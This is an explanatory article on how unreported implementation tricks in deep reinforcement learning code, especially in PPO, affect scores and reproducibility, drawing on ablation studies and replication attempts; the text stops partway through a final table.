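# Unreported implementation tricks and reproducibility in deep reinforcement learning

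## What are implementation tricks, and why does deep reinforcement learning depend on them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that adjusts is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of tunable numbers called weights. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, dates the field's rise to 2015, when a system called DQN (Deep Q-Network) learned to play arcade games at superhuman levels.

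Researchers usually present a new algorithm as a few equations and a table of scores. The code that produced the scores also contains implementation tricks, which are design choices that authors seldom discuss. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built more than 50 design choices, many of them of this kind, into a single program and trained over 250,000 agents with different combinations. Making the initial random weights in the network's last layer smaller raised performance by 66% on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot.

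### A pole on a cart

A toy problem called CartPole introduces the vocabulary. A pole stands on a cart, and the agent has to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page gives the rules. At each step, the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then chooses a push and receives a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. If neither happens, the environment stops the episode after 500 steps.

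The policy is the rule that turns the four numbers into a push. The return is the total reward from an episode, so in CartPole it is simply the number of steps the pole survives. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a perfect episode of 500 steps has a discounted return of about 99. The value function gives the agent's expected return from a given state under its current policy. An upright pole near the centre has a high value, while a pole at 11 degrees and falling has a value of perhaps 1 or 2. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state, and algorithms commonly estimate it as the return minus the value. If the value network predicts 60, the agent pushes left, and the return is 75, the estimated advantage is +15. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights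 to make a left push more likely in similar states.

CartPole is too easy to justify publishing a new algorithm, so most experiments in this field use one of two harder families of tasks. The Arcade Learning Environment offers around 60 Atari games, in which the agent typically sees the screen and chooses among up to 18 joystick actions. MuJoCo, a physics simulator, is used for tasks in which the agent controls simulated bodies such as Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The actions in these tasks are continuous quantities instead of button presses.

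ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) opens with an invented master's student who reads the paper on PPO, a popular algorithm that improves a policy in limited steps, and finds it pretty straightforward. His implementation soon balances a pole, but he gets stuck when he tries the harder Atari and MuJoCo tasks. The post lists 37 details collected from the official code to match that code's scores.

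### What counts as a trick

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, use the term "code-level optimizations" for "algorithm augmentations found only in implementations or described as auxiliary details". These choices change how training works, but a reader of the algorithm's paper would miss them or consider them minor. Reward scaling in PPO is a standard example. The official code divides every reward by a running estimate of how much the discounted rewards vary, while the equations in the PPO paper use the unscaled reward.

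A hyperparameter is a number or option that the researcher sets before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. A reported hyperparameter is not a trick, however much it matters. The categories overlap because many tricks have hyperparameters of their own, such as the limit used in the trick of clipping rewards.

The difference between a bug and a trick is intention. PPO's code shuffles the data it has collected and splits it into small batches, so that every data point is used. An ICLR Blog Track post lists a common mistake in rewritten versions of the code, which is to draw each batch at random from the collected data, so that some points are never used.

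Environment settings change the task, not the learning algorithm. In Atari games with several lives, a researcher can choose whether losing one life ends the episode. Castro found that this choice can strongly affect scores. The option is on by default in the popular software libraries CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, but off in Gymnasium and Dopamine. Two researchers who report results on Breakout may therefore have trained on different tasks without knowing it.

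Engstrom and colleagues explicitly exclude the choice of general software from implementation tricks. This covers toolkits for building neural networks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two best known. They exclude it because a trick intentionally alters the training algorithm, while a toolkit is only meant to run it.

The distinction between hyperparameters and tricks is not always clear. Adam, the routine that converts errors into weight changes, contains a small constant called epsilon that prevents division by zero. The official PPO code sets epsilon to 0.00001, while the default is 0.00000001 in PyTorch and 0.0000001 in TensorFlow. According to a post on the ICLR Blog Track, the PPO paper does not mention the constant and the official program offers no option for changing it. Epsilon has the form of a hyperparameter, but it counts as a trick by the definition above because it is unreported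 and changes unnoticed when someone rewrites the program in another toolkit. It is possibly a harmless trick, since the post lists it for fidelity to the original code and gives no evidence that it affects scores.

Bugs can also become implementation details that others copy. When a CartPole episode stops at 500 steps, the pole is still standing, so the program should estimate the value of continuing. The official PPO code instead treats the time limit like a fall and assigns the future a value of zero. The post describes this as wrong but reproduces it to match the original code.

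### Why small choices matter so much

In supervised learning, which is used for image recognition, a network trains on a fixed collection of examples with known answers. The correct answer for a photograph of a cat is always "cat", however the network changes. Small choices matter in supervised learning too, but Engstrom and colleagues describe deep reinforcement learning as not nearly as reliable, and the differences in set-up explain much of the gap.

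The agent produces its own training data. A CartPole policy that always pushes left, for example, will collect data on almost nothing but falling poles. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced deep networks to Atari games, pointed out that the data change as the algorithm learns new behaviour, whereas deep learning methods assume a fixed source. Successive game states also closely resemble one another, while most deep learning methods assume independent examples. The agent's dependence on its own data may explain why starting weights have such a lasting effect, since the first actions determine the first data, and those data shape the policy that collects the next batch. Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results when the untrained policy chose small actions centred on zero, whatever it observed.

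The answers move as well. DQN trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the return from taking action a in state s. The target for each prediction is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The right-hand side contains the network's own output, so every correction to the network also alters the answers it is supposed to learn. DQN's designers softened the problem by computing the targets with an older copy of the network, which the program refreshes only now and then. Algorithms like PPO have a version of the same problem, because their value network has to predict the returns of a policy that changes with every update.

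The size of the learning targets is also unknown in advance. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that in supervised learning one can usually inspect the data first and rescale them, whereas an agent finds out how large the rewards are only by receiving them. Rewards in Pong never exceed 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. By their analysis of ordinary gradient descent, doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers of the network. DQN's designers wanted one set of hyperparameters for all games, so they clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

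Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the effect of reward clipping by training a variant of DQN on 57 games and recording the typical size of the gradient, the signal that drives each weight change. Clipping reduced the range of sizes across games from more than six orders of magnitude to almost four. Their own method, Pop-Art, which rescales the targets continuously during learning, reduced it to less than two. No single learning rate can suit updates that differ a millionfold, so the scale of the rewards has to be controlled in some way.

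But clipping also changes what the agent is trying to do, which is easy to overlook because the line of code looks like a routine numerical adjustment. A pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth far less than a ghost, but after clipping both are worth 1. The clipped agent therefore had no reason to prefer ghosts, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt them. Across the 57 games, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32, and the median difference was a negligible 0.4%, but scores on individual games differed greatly in both directions.

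These difficulties feed one another. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores a batch of states, actions and rewards.
2. The algorithm corrects the value network on that batch. All states share the same weights, so the predictions also shift for states outside the batch.
3. The algorithm then improves the policy by following the shifted values. This changes the agent's actions, again including those in states outside the batch.
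4. The altered policy leads the agent to different states and rewards, and the altered values enter the next targets.
5. The next update starts from both distortions and adds its own.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call the unintended shifts in steps 2 and 3 "churn". For a small update, the churn in the predicted value of another state is roughly α × k × δ, where α is the learning rate, δ is the error on the state being trained on, and k measures how strongly the network ties the two states together. The formula suggests how tricks affect churn. Reward scaling changes δ, the network's starting weights and shape change k, and lowering the learning rate over time shrinks α.

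Churn can be large. Tang and Berseth cite a 2022 finding by Schaul and colleagues that, in a variant of DQN, one ordinary batch update changed the preferred action in about 10% of stored states. Tang and Berseth tested whether churn does harm by penalizing changes to the network's outputs for a separate batch of data. The penalty reduced churn and improved either the final score or the speed of learning across a range of algorithms and tasks. This is decent evidence that the loop damages learning, but it doesn't establish how much of any particular trick's effect comes from churn. The connection drawn from the formula remains an inference.

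A loop of this kind also makes choices depend on each other. When Andrychowicz and colleagues set all their options at random, the agents learned little or nothing, so the researchers had to start from a configuration known to work and vary related options in groups. If someone rebuilding an algorithm from its description leaves out one trick, settings that worked with it can fail. Even with identical settings, Henderson, Islam and colleagues got very different results from different seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017).

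### Reproduction and replication

Researchers can check a published result in two ways. Reproduction means obtaining the result again with the original code and settings, while replication means obtaining it with a new program written from the paper's description. Tricks that the paper leaves out are still present in a reproduction, even if nobody knows about them, but are missing from a replication.

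The literature uses "reproducibility" and "replication" inconsistently. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) follows the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, in tying "reproducibility" to the original code and data. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) uses "independent reproducibility" to mean replication. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "A Replication Study", although the researchers used the original materials whenever they could get them.

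Releasing code makes AI research much easier to reproduce. Gundersen and colleagues tried to repeat highly cited AI studies and at least partly succeeded with 86% of those that had shared both code and data, compared with 33% of those that had shared only data. The second figure is in effect a replication rate, since somebody had to write the missing code. The percentages come from small samples, 6 of 7 papers and 5 of 15, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). That paper applies the two rates to the whole field and estimates that the reproducible share of empirical AI papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, though 22 papers are a small sample for such a broad estimate.

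The benefit of releasing code is much harder to find for replication. Raff tried to implement 255 machine learning papers without looking at the authors' code, and counted an attempt as successful if his own program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. His success had no statistically significant relationship with whether the authors had released code (p = 0.213), but it did with whether they had specified their hyperparameters. Raff made all the attempts himself and chose papers that interested him from across machine learning, so 63.5% is not an estimate for deep reinforcement learning. The non-significant result also does not prove that releasing code has no effect. It is plausible, though, because releasing code does not add missing steps to a paper's description, and Hicsonmez and colleagues note that page limits commonly leave some details only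 in the code.

Raff also sent questions about 50 of the papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. He says a reply may also have motivated him to keep trying, but the most likely explanation for much of the gap is that the authors knew things they had not written down.

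## What does the code of PPO, a standard algorithm, do that its paper barely says?

PPO is a convenient case for studying implementation tricks because its equations are short and its code is public. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI presented it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler successor to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). OpenAI released the code in a collection called Baselines. Researchers still start from the same equations. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, opens its technical background with them.

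### How TRPO and PPO limit a policy update

Both algorithms collect a batch of experience, improve the policy on that batch, and repeat. Write π_θ(a|s) for the probability that a policy network with weights θ chooses action a in state s, and π_old(a|s) for the same probability under the policy that collected the batch. The ratio

ρ = π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

measures how much more likely the action has become. If the old policy pushed the CartPole cart left with probability 0.5 and the new one does so with probability 0.6, ρ is 1.2.

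TRPO solves this problem:

maximize E[ρA] over θ, subject to E[KL(π_old(·|s), π_θ(·|s))] ≤ δ

E is the average over the batch and A is the estimated advantage of the action taken. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. The dots mean that it compares the probabilities of all the actions in state s. The number δ is the largest average difference allowed. For the change from 0.5 to 0.6, with two possible pushes, the divergence is

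0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.02.

Engstrom and colleagues used δ values from 0.04 to 0.13 for TRPO on three robot tasks, so an average change of this size would be well within the limit.

TRPO needs the limit because the advantages describe the old policy. If the new policy behaves very differently, it reaches states that the batch doesn't cover, and the estimates are no longer reliable. Enforcing the limit takes a lot of computation. TRPO approximates the objective with a linear function and the constraint with a quadratic one, and runs a separate numerical procedure to find each step.

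PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective instead:

maximize E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)] over θ

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. The hyperparameter ε is typically 0.2. Suppose a left push has an advantage A of +15. At ρ = 1.2, its term in the objective is 18. Raising ρ to 1.5 would increase ρA to 22.5, but the clipped version stays at 18 and the objective uses the smaller value, so making the push even more likely doesn't increase its term.

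The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. Suppose the advantage is −15 but the push has become more likely, with ρ = 1.5. The unclipped term is −22.5 and the clipped term is −18. The minimum is −22.5, which still depends on ρ, so the gradient can still make the push less likely.

The policy can overshoot despite clipping. At the first update on a new batch, the old and new policies are identical, so every ratio equals 1 and nothing is clipped. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the size of this update therefore depends on the steepness of the objective and on the method that turns gradients into weight changes. PPO then keeps updating on the same batch. With the paper's MuJoCo settings, the program collects 2,048 time steps, splits them into minibatches of 64 and goes through them ten times, for a total of 320 updates. Anything that alters the size of those updates can also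 alter how far the policy moves, even if it isn't in the formula.

The value network trains at the same time. In the paper, its loss is an ordinary squared error, (V(s) − V_targ)², where V(s) is the predicted return and V_targ is the target computed from the batch. The complete objective subtracts this error times a coefficient and can add a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random enough to explore.

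### Nine additions and two mentions

Engstrom and colleagues found nine further mechanisms in the Baselines version of PPO. The table compares them with the text of the original paper, including its appendix.

| Addition | What the official code does | Mention in the PPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far a value prediction can usefully move in one update | None; the paper gives the plain squared error |
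| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by a running standard deviation | None |
| Orthogonal initialization | Starts the weights from special matrices, scaled differently by layer | None |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate towards zero during training | For Atari; the MuJoCo settings give a fixed rate |
| Reward clipping | Cuts off scaled rewards, usually at −10 and 10 | None |
| Observation normalization | Shifts and rescales each input | None |
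| Observation clipping | Cuts off normalized inputs, usually at −10 and 10 | None |
| Tanh activations | Squashes signals between network layers | For the MuJoCo tasks |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks gradients whose overall length exceeds 0.5 | None |

The paper mentions both briefly, tanh in a sentence describing the network and the annealing in the list of Atari hyperparameters. Schulman and colleagues tested their objective by removing parts of it. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 over seven robot tasks with clipping at ε = 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty on policy change. They reported no such test for any of the nine additions.

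It would be unfair to conclude that they used all nine and kept quiet about seven. The official program has changed since the paper, and the list describes a later version. The ICLR Blog Track post that catalogues PPO's details traces the history:

- On July 20, 2017, OpenAI released the program that accompanied the paper, called pposgd.
- On November 16, 2017, the maintainers added a rewritten version, ppo2, and renamed the old one ppo1. One maintainer suggested that ppo2 should make better use of graphics processors.
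- In August and October 2018, after further revisions, they published benchmark scores for ppo2 on MuJoCo and Atari.
- On January 31, 2020, they made the last change that the post records.

According to the post, Engstrom and colleagues studied ppo2, but the PPO paper's scores came from the first program. Some of the nine additions may therefore have been made after the paper was published. Researchers who want to rebuild PPO face the same problem either way, because later libraries copied ppo2.

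The revisions changed the results too. In the Atari game Breakout, the post reports 274.8 points for the paper, 114.26 for the October 2018 version and about 409 for the 2020 version. Scores on the robot task Hopper changed little, from roughly 2,250 to 2,316 and then 2,449. The runs differ in more than the code (the paper used an older release of the MuJoCo tasks, for example), so not every difference is due to a revision. But the increase from 114 to 409 in Breakout is hard to dismiss, and the post does not trace it to particular lines of code.

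Some settings that the paper does report are different in the code. For Atari, the paper specifies three passes over each batch, a coefficient of 1 on the value error, and an ε that shrinks to zero during training. The settings that the post copied from ppo2 have four passes and a constant ε of 0.1, and the default coefficient on the value error in *ppo2.py*, the file with the main training loop, is 0.5.

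### Rewards and value predictions

Reward scaling is the least obvious of the nine. The simplest approach would be to divide each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards, but the value network has to predict returns, not single rewards. The program can't use the actual returns for scaling because it hasn't seen the future rewards yet. It therefore keeps a discounted sum of past rewards as a stand-in:

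R_t = γR_{t−1} + r_t, starting from R₀ = 0

scaled reward = r_t / SD(R₁, …, R_t)

Here r_t is the reward at step t and SD is the standard deviation of all the running sums so far. CartPole makes the calculation easy because every reward is 1. With γ = 0.99, the first three steps look like this:

| Step | Reward | Running sum R | Standard deviation so far | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | Undefined |
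| 2 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.97 | 0.80 | 1.24 |

For the third step, the mean of 1, 1.99 and 2.97 is about 1.99. The average squared distance from that mean is about 0.647. Its square root, the population standard deviation, is about 0.804 (the population version divides by the number of values, 3, rather than by 2). The third reward enters training as 1/0.804, or about 1.24.

If every reward is ten times larger, the running sums become 10, 19.9 and 29.7, their standard deviation becomes 8.04, and the third reward enters training as 10/8.04, which is again 1.24. The scale of the rewards cancels out, so one learning rate can work for tasks with very different scores.

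In the same example, the standard deviation is zero after one step, so real programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The agent earned the same reward at steps 2 and 3, but the scaled reward used in training was 2.02 at step 2 and 1.24 at step 3. If the first episode lasted a perfect 500 steps, the standard deviation would reach about 24 and the last reward would be scaled to only 0.04. This drift in the scaled rewards slows as data accumulate, but it returns whenever the policy improves enough to change the spread of the running sums.

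The program does not subtract the mean. Subtracting it from CartPole's rewards would turn every 1 into a 0, so the agent's total reward would be the same however long it kept the pole up. Dividing by a positive number keeps the sign of every reward and, as long as the number is constant, does not change which policy is best.

Programmers can easily introduce small errors when they rewrite this routine. Engstrom and colleagues' pseudocode never resets the running sum to zero, whereas Stable Baselines' *Source code for stable_baselines.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* resets it at the end of each episode. Without the reset, rewards from one episode affect the statistics of the next. According to a note in Gymnasium, a standard library of reinforcement learning environments, its predecessor Gym computed the discounted sum incorrectly from version 0.25 until a correction in version 0.27. Updating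 the library during that period could by itself have changed how a training run behaved.

The code also clips scaled rewards to between −10 and 10, although Engstrom and colleagues also mention limits of −5 and 5. None of the defined rewards in the table comes close to being clipped. Clipping matters for rare, very large rewards and at the start of training, when the standard deviation is still tiny. It is much milder than the clipping in Atari, where every positive reward becomes 1. The ICLR Blog Track post reports no clear evidence that clipping helps once the rewards have been scaled.

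Value clipping changes how the value network learns. Instead of the squared error in the paper, the code minimizes

L = max[(V − V_targ)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − V_targ)²],

where V is the current prediction, V_old is the prediction from before the update and ε is the same number that PPO uses to clip the policy ratio. Suppose V_old is 60, the target is 75 and ε is 0.2. If the prediction has risen to 61, the ordinary squared error is (61 − 75)² = 196. The clipped prediction is 60.2, with an error of (60.2 − 75)², or about 219. The maximum picks 219, which stays the same however V changes nearby, so this example no longer pulls the prediction upwards. If the prediction has instead fallen to 59, the ordinary error of 256 is the larger one, and the network continues to correct it.

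Value clipping is meant to keep the value network from changing too much after each batch, which might steady the targets and advantages that depend on it. In this example, the prediction can usefully move only 0.2 towards a target that is 15 away. The limit is in the units of the value function, so how strict it is depends on the size of the rewards. After reward scaling, returns vary by about 1 and a step of 0.2 is reasonable. Without scaling, the same setting could make the value network learn very slowly. Stable Baselines lets users avoid this problem by setting a separate range for value clipping. Later tests found that value clipping either made no difference or did harm.

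### Observations and the network

The robots' sensors measure quantities such as joint angles and speeds, which have different units. Even in CartPole, the cart's position can reach 2.4 while the pole's angle, in radians, stays below about 0.21. A network that receives the raw numbers will initially respond more to the larger ones, whether or not they matter more. Observation normalization subtracts each input's running mean and divides by its running standard deviation, so that all inputs vary on a similar scale.

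The ICLR Blog Track post that catalogues these details mistakenly describes dividing by the variance. The Stable Baselines code divides by the variance's square root, the standard deviation. If a sensor's readings have a standard deviation of 10, the code produces inputs with a standard deviation of 1, whereas dividing by the variance would give 0.1.

Normalization also makes the running means and standard deviations part of the trained agent. Someone who saves only the network's weights can't recover the agent's behaviour, because the same sensor readings would then produce different inputs to the network.

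Observation clipping limits the normalized inputs, usually to between −10 and 10. If a contact sensor reads zero for thousands of steps, its standard deviation will be close to zero, and without clipping the first real contact would reach the network as an enormous number.

The official PPO network for robot tasks has two layers of 64 units and applies tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, after each. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, which keeps signals from growing without limit as they pass through the network. But tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, so a unit that receives them almost stops learning. This is another reason to normalize the observations first.

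The code sets the starting weights by orthogonal initialization. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a signal without changing its length, which keeps signals from fading or exploding as they pass through an untrained network. The code multiplies the matrices by √2 in the hidden layers, by 1 in the last layer of the value network and by 0.01 in the last layer of the policy network. The factor of 0.01 makes an untrained CartPole policy choose left and right with almost equal probability in every state. On robot tasks, it centres the first actions near zero, which a post on the ICLR Blog Track connects with the benefit Andrychowicz and colleagues measured.

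This trick is also easy to miss in the code, because PPO's initialization routine is in the folder for A2C, a different algorithm. The post suggests that this is a general hazard of well-organized software, because dividing a large library into reusable files scatters the details of any one algorithm among them.

### The size of each weight change

Learning-rate annealing shrinks the weight changes as training goes on. For robot tasks, the official settings start the learning rate at 0.0003 and lower it linearly to zero. Large changes help an untrained agent improve quickly, while smaller changes later make it less likely that an update will ruin a good policy. The schedule depends on the planned length of training. After 500,000 steps, the rate is 0.00015 in a run planned for one million steps but 0.000225 in a run planned for two million. Two researchers can therefore use the same code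 and starting rate and have different agents after the same number of steps.

Users can also easily omit the declining learning-rate schedule by accident. In *ppo2.py*, the learning rate defaults to a constant 0.0003. The schedule is in a separate file of settings for each family of tasks, so a user who calls the training function directly, without those settings, gets the constant rate.

Gradient clipping limits how much one unusual minibatch can change the weights. The code treats the gradients of all the weights as one vector and computes its length, the square root of the sum of the squares. If the length exceeds 0.5, the code scales the vector down to length 0.5 without changing its direction. For instance, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.3, 0.4).

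The policy and value networks share this limit on gradient size. If the rewards are large, the value network's errors are also large and can dominate the combined gradient. Clipping then shrinks the policy's part along with the rest, even if the policy's own gradient was small. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since the Adam optimizer also adjusts for the size of recent gradients. Still, an experiment that switches off reward scaling may also change the effect of gradient clipping.

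Engstrom and colleagues list gradient clipping among their nine implementation tricks, but their published settings for PPO give its limit as −1, which presumably means they switched it off. If so, the PPO in their experiments was not an exact copy of the official program either.

### The rest of the catalogue

The ICLR Blog Track post sorts its 37 details into 13 core ones, 9 for Atari, 9 for robot tasks and other continuous actions, 5 for networks with memory, and 1 for games that need several choices at once. The list includes PPO's clipped objective itself and a set of diagnostic measurements that don't affect training, so not all of the details are unreported tricks. The nine additions are all on the list, and several of the other details affect learning just as directly.

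Before each weight change, PPO's code rescales the advantages by subtracting the minibatch's mean advantage and dividing by its standard deviation. If three actions in a minibatch have advantages of 15, 10 and 5, all three did better than expected. After rescaling, their values are about 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the code makes the third action less likely. The code also reshuffles the data into new minibatches on every pass, so the same action can have a positive value in one pass and a negative value in the next, depending on the other actions in its minibatch. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this normalization made little difference to scores.

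If all rewards and value predictions grew tenfold, the advantages would too, but dividing them by their standard deviation would cancel the change. Reward scaling therefore probably affects training mainly through the value network, which has to produce predictions of the right size.

The code also has to handle actions outside the permitted range. On robot tasks, the policy draws each action from a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower bound. Suppose a motor accepts values from −1 to 1 and the policy draws 1.3. The code sends 1 to the simulator but stores 1.3 in the training data, because ρ must be computed from the probability of the action the policy drew. Storing 1 instead would make ρ wrong for every out-of-range action.

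Some details are in the paper and still go wrong. Schulman and colleagues describe collecting experience in segments of fixed length. With two copies of an environment and segments of 100 steps, for example, the agent learns from 200 steps at a time, whether or not any episode has finished. The value network fills in the missing future. The estimate of the advantage at step t is

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, with δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

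and the sum stops at the end of the segment. Each δ compares the prediction for one state with the reward that followed plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The hyperparameter λ, usually 0.95, controls how much weight later steps receive.

A common mistake is to wait for whole episodes instead. That works for CartPole, but an Atari episode can last 100,000 steps, and the program would have to store all of them before it could learn. According to an earlier draft of the ICLR Blog Track post, this mistake appears in public code and even in submissions to prominent conferences, and the pseudocode in the PPO paper is too simplified to fully reflect the program.

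At least one detail has no known rationale. In Atari games that wait for the player to press the fire button, the code presses it automatically. The post reports finding no publication that introduced this step, and it cites conversations indicating that people at OpenAI and DeepMind did not know where it came from.

Phasic Policy Gradient, a later OpenAI method that trains the policy and the value function in separate phases, has the same problem. According to CleanRL's *Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG)*, the library's developers found several details in the original code that were missing from the paper, and judged them important for reproducing its results.

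### What one replication cost

Matthew Rahtz kept unusually detailed records while trying to rebuild a deep reinforcement learning system. His *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes a method from OpenAI and DeepMind in which people compare pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour. A network called the reward predictor learns from these comparisons, and the agent trains on the predicted rewards. Rahtz wrote his own program, so this was a replication, though of a different method from PPO.

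He expected the side project to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took eight. Getting the first version to work on a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing it. He spent about $850 on rented computers and also used 1,500 hours on his university's machines.

Normalization problems delayed him the longest. The policy and the reward predictor had separate training loops, and he had forgotten to normalize the observations in the reward predictor's loop. His reward normalization also had a bug. Training runs failed for a couple of months before he found the cause, because the program didn't crash and the reward predictor's accuracy looked fine. He got a clue when he gave the network the differences between successive video frames and training improved far more than he could explain. Subtracting one frame from the next had set the unchanging background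 to zero, which partly made up for the missing normalization.

Rahtz blames himself for the omission, so his story is not evidence that the original paper left anything out. It does illustrate why a missing trick is so hard to find. Rahtz knew about the normalization step and had only forgotten to apply it in one place. A reader who had never heard of the step would have a harder time finding the problem. Rahtz recommends consulting John Schulman's code for computing running statistics, which is tricky to get right.

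Correcting another error, by contrast, stopped training from working at all, although the reward predictor's accuracy again looked the same. The predictor used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It processed two clips with identical copies of the network, and Rahtz realized that his code was switching off different parts in each copy.

Near the end of the project, he wrote some final tests and could not train an agent on even his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square. He went back to the settings that had worked before and ran them three more times, and only one run succeeded.

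## How much of PPO's advantage comes from the tricks?

In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues tested whether PPO's clipped objective explained why it scored better than TRPO on many benchmark tasks, as researchers widely believed. They concluded that most of the improvement came from implementation tricks. Other researchers have since retested parts of their argument, with mixed results.

### Sixteen versions of PPO

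Engstrom and colleagues first tested whether individual tricks affected PPO's performance. Nine tricks, each on or off, give 512 combinations, but they had enough computing power for only four tricks, or 16 combinations. They chose value clipping, reward scaling, orthogonal initialization with layer-by-layer scaling, and learning-rate annealing.

They trained every version on Walker2d and Humanoid with a range of learning rates and five seeds. For each version they kept the learning rate with the best average reward, which left 80 agents per task. To measure each trick's effect, they compared the final rewards of the 40 agents that had it with those of the 40 that didn't. Each group of 40 contains every combination of the other three tricks, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single set-up.

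Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each had a marked effect on the rewards, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores within the range of settings tested. The paper does not list value clipping among the tricks with a marked effect. It presents these results as histograms, without a score for each trick, so they can't be used to rank the tricks. The experiment also did not isolate the other five tricks, including observation normalization, which later turned out to be important.

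### Separating the algorithm from the tricks

PPO and TRPO differ in how they limit a policy update, but the usual PPO program also has tricks that the TRPO program lacks. Engstrom and colleagues therefore built the two missing combinations. PPO-M, for "minimal", is PPO without the tricks, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. They trained at least 80 agents for each score:

| Version | Tricks | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
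|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Without its tricks, PPO did no better than plain TRPO on Walker2d. Its score was 56 points lower, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

The paper condenses the table into two measures. "Average algorithmic improvement" (AAI) compares PPO with TRPO, once with tricks and once without, and takes the larger difference. "Average code-level improvement" (ACLI) takes the larger of the two differences that the tricks make. For Walker2d:

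AAI = max(|3,292 − 3,050|, |2,735 − 2,791|) = max(242, 56) = 242

ACLI = max(|3,292 − 2,735|, |3,050 − 2,791|) = max(557, 259) = 557

Adding the tricks therefore changed the score by up to 557 points, and switching the algorithm changed it by up to 242. The corresponding figures in the paper are 421 and 99 for Hopper (the scores in the table give 423, not 421) and 444 and 224 for Humanoid.

Both measures are called averages, but their formulas take maxima. Averaging instead would give 408 for the tricks and 149 for the algorithm on Walker2d, 397 and 73 on Hopper, and 288 and 156 on Humanoid. The mislabelling therefore doesn't change the finding that the tricks have the larger effect on all three tasks.

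The absolute values are a bigger problem because they don't show which algorithm scored higher. On Humanoid, the 224 points are TRPO's lead over PPO when both use the tricks, which is more than the 132 points the tricks add to PPO. Engstrom and colleagues write that the choice of core algorithm does not seem to affect reward significantly when both algorithms use the tricks or neither does. This is hard to reconcile with the Humanoid results, where the confidence intervals are 785 to 827 for PPO and 979 to 1,083 for TRPO+ (TRPO with the tricks).

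### Dividing the credit

PPO outscores TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d. The percentage of that lead that comes from the tricks may depend on which of two ways we use to get from one algorithm to the other.

Adding the tricks to TRPO first raises the score from 2,791 to 3,050, a gain of 259, and switching to PPO then adds another 242. In this order, the tricks account for 52% of the total gain of 501. If the switch comes first, the score falls from 2,791 to 2,735 and the tricks then add 557, which is 111% of the total gain.

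Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the tricks help PPO more than they help TRPO, so the gain from combining the two changes can't be split into one part for each. One reasonable compromise is to average over both orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Applied to the published scores, it gives:

| Task | PPO's lead over TRPO | Gain from tricks, added first | Gain from tricks, added second | Average share |
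|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | 259 | 557 | 81% |
| Hopper | 470 | 423 | 371 | 84% |
| Humanoid | 220 | 444 | 132 | 131% |

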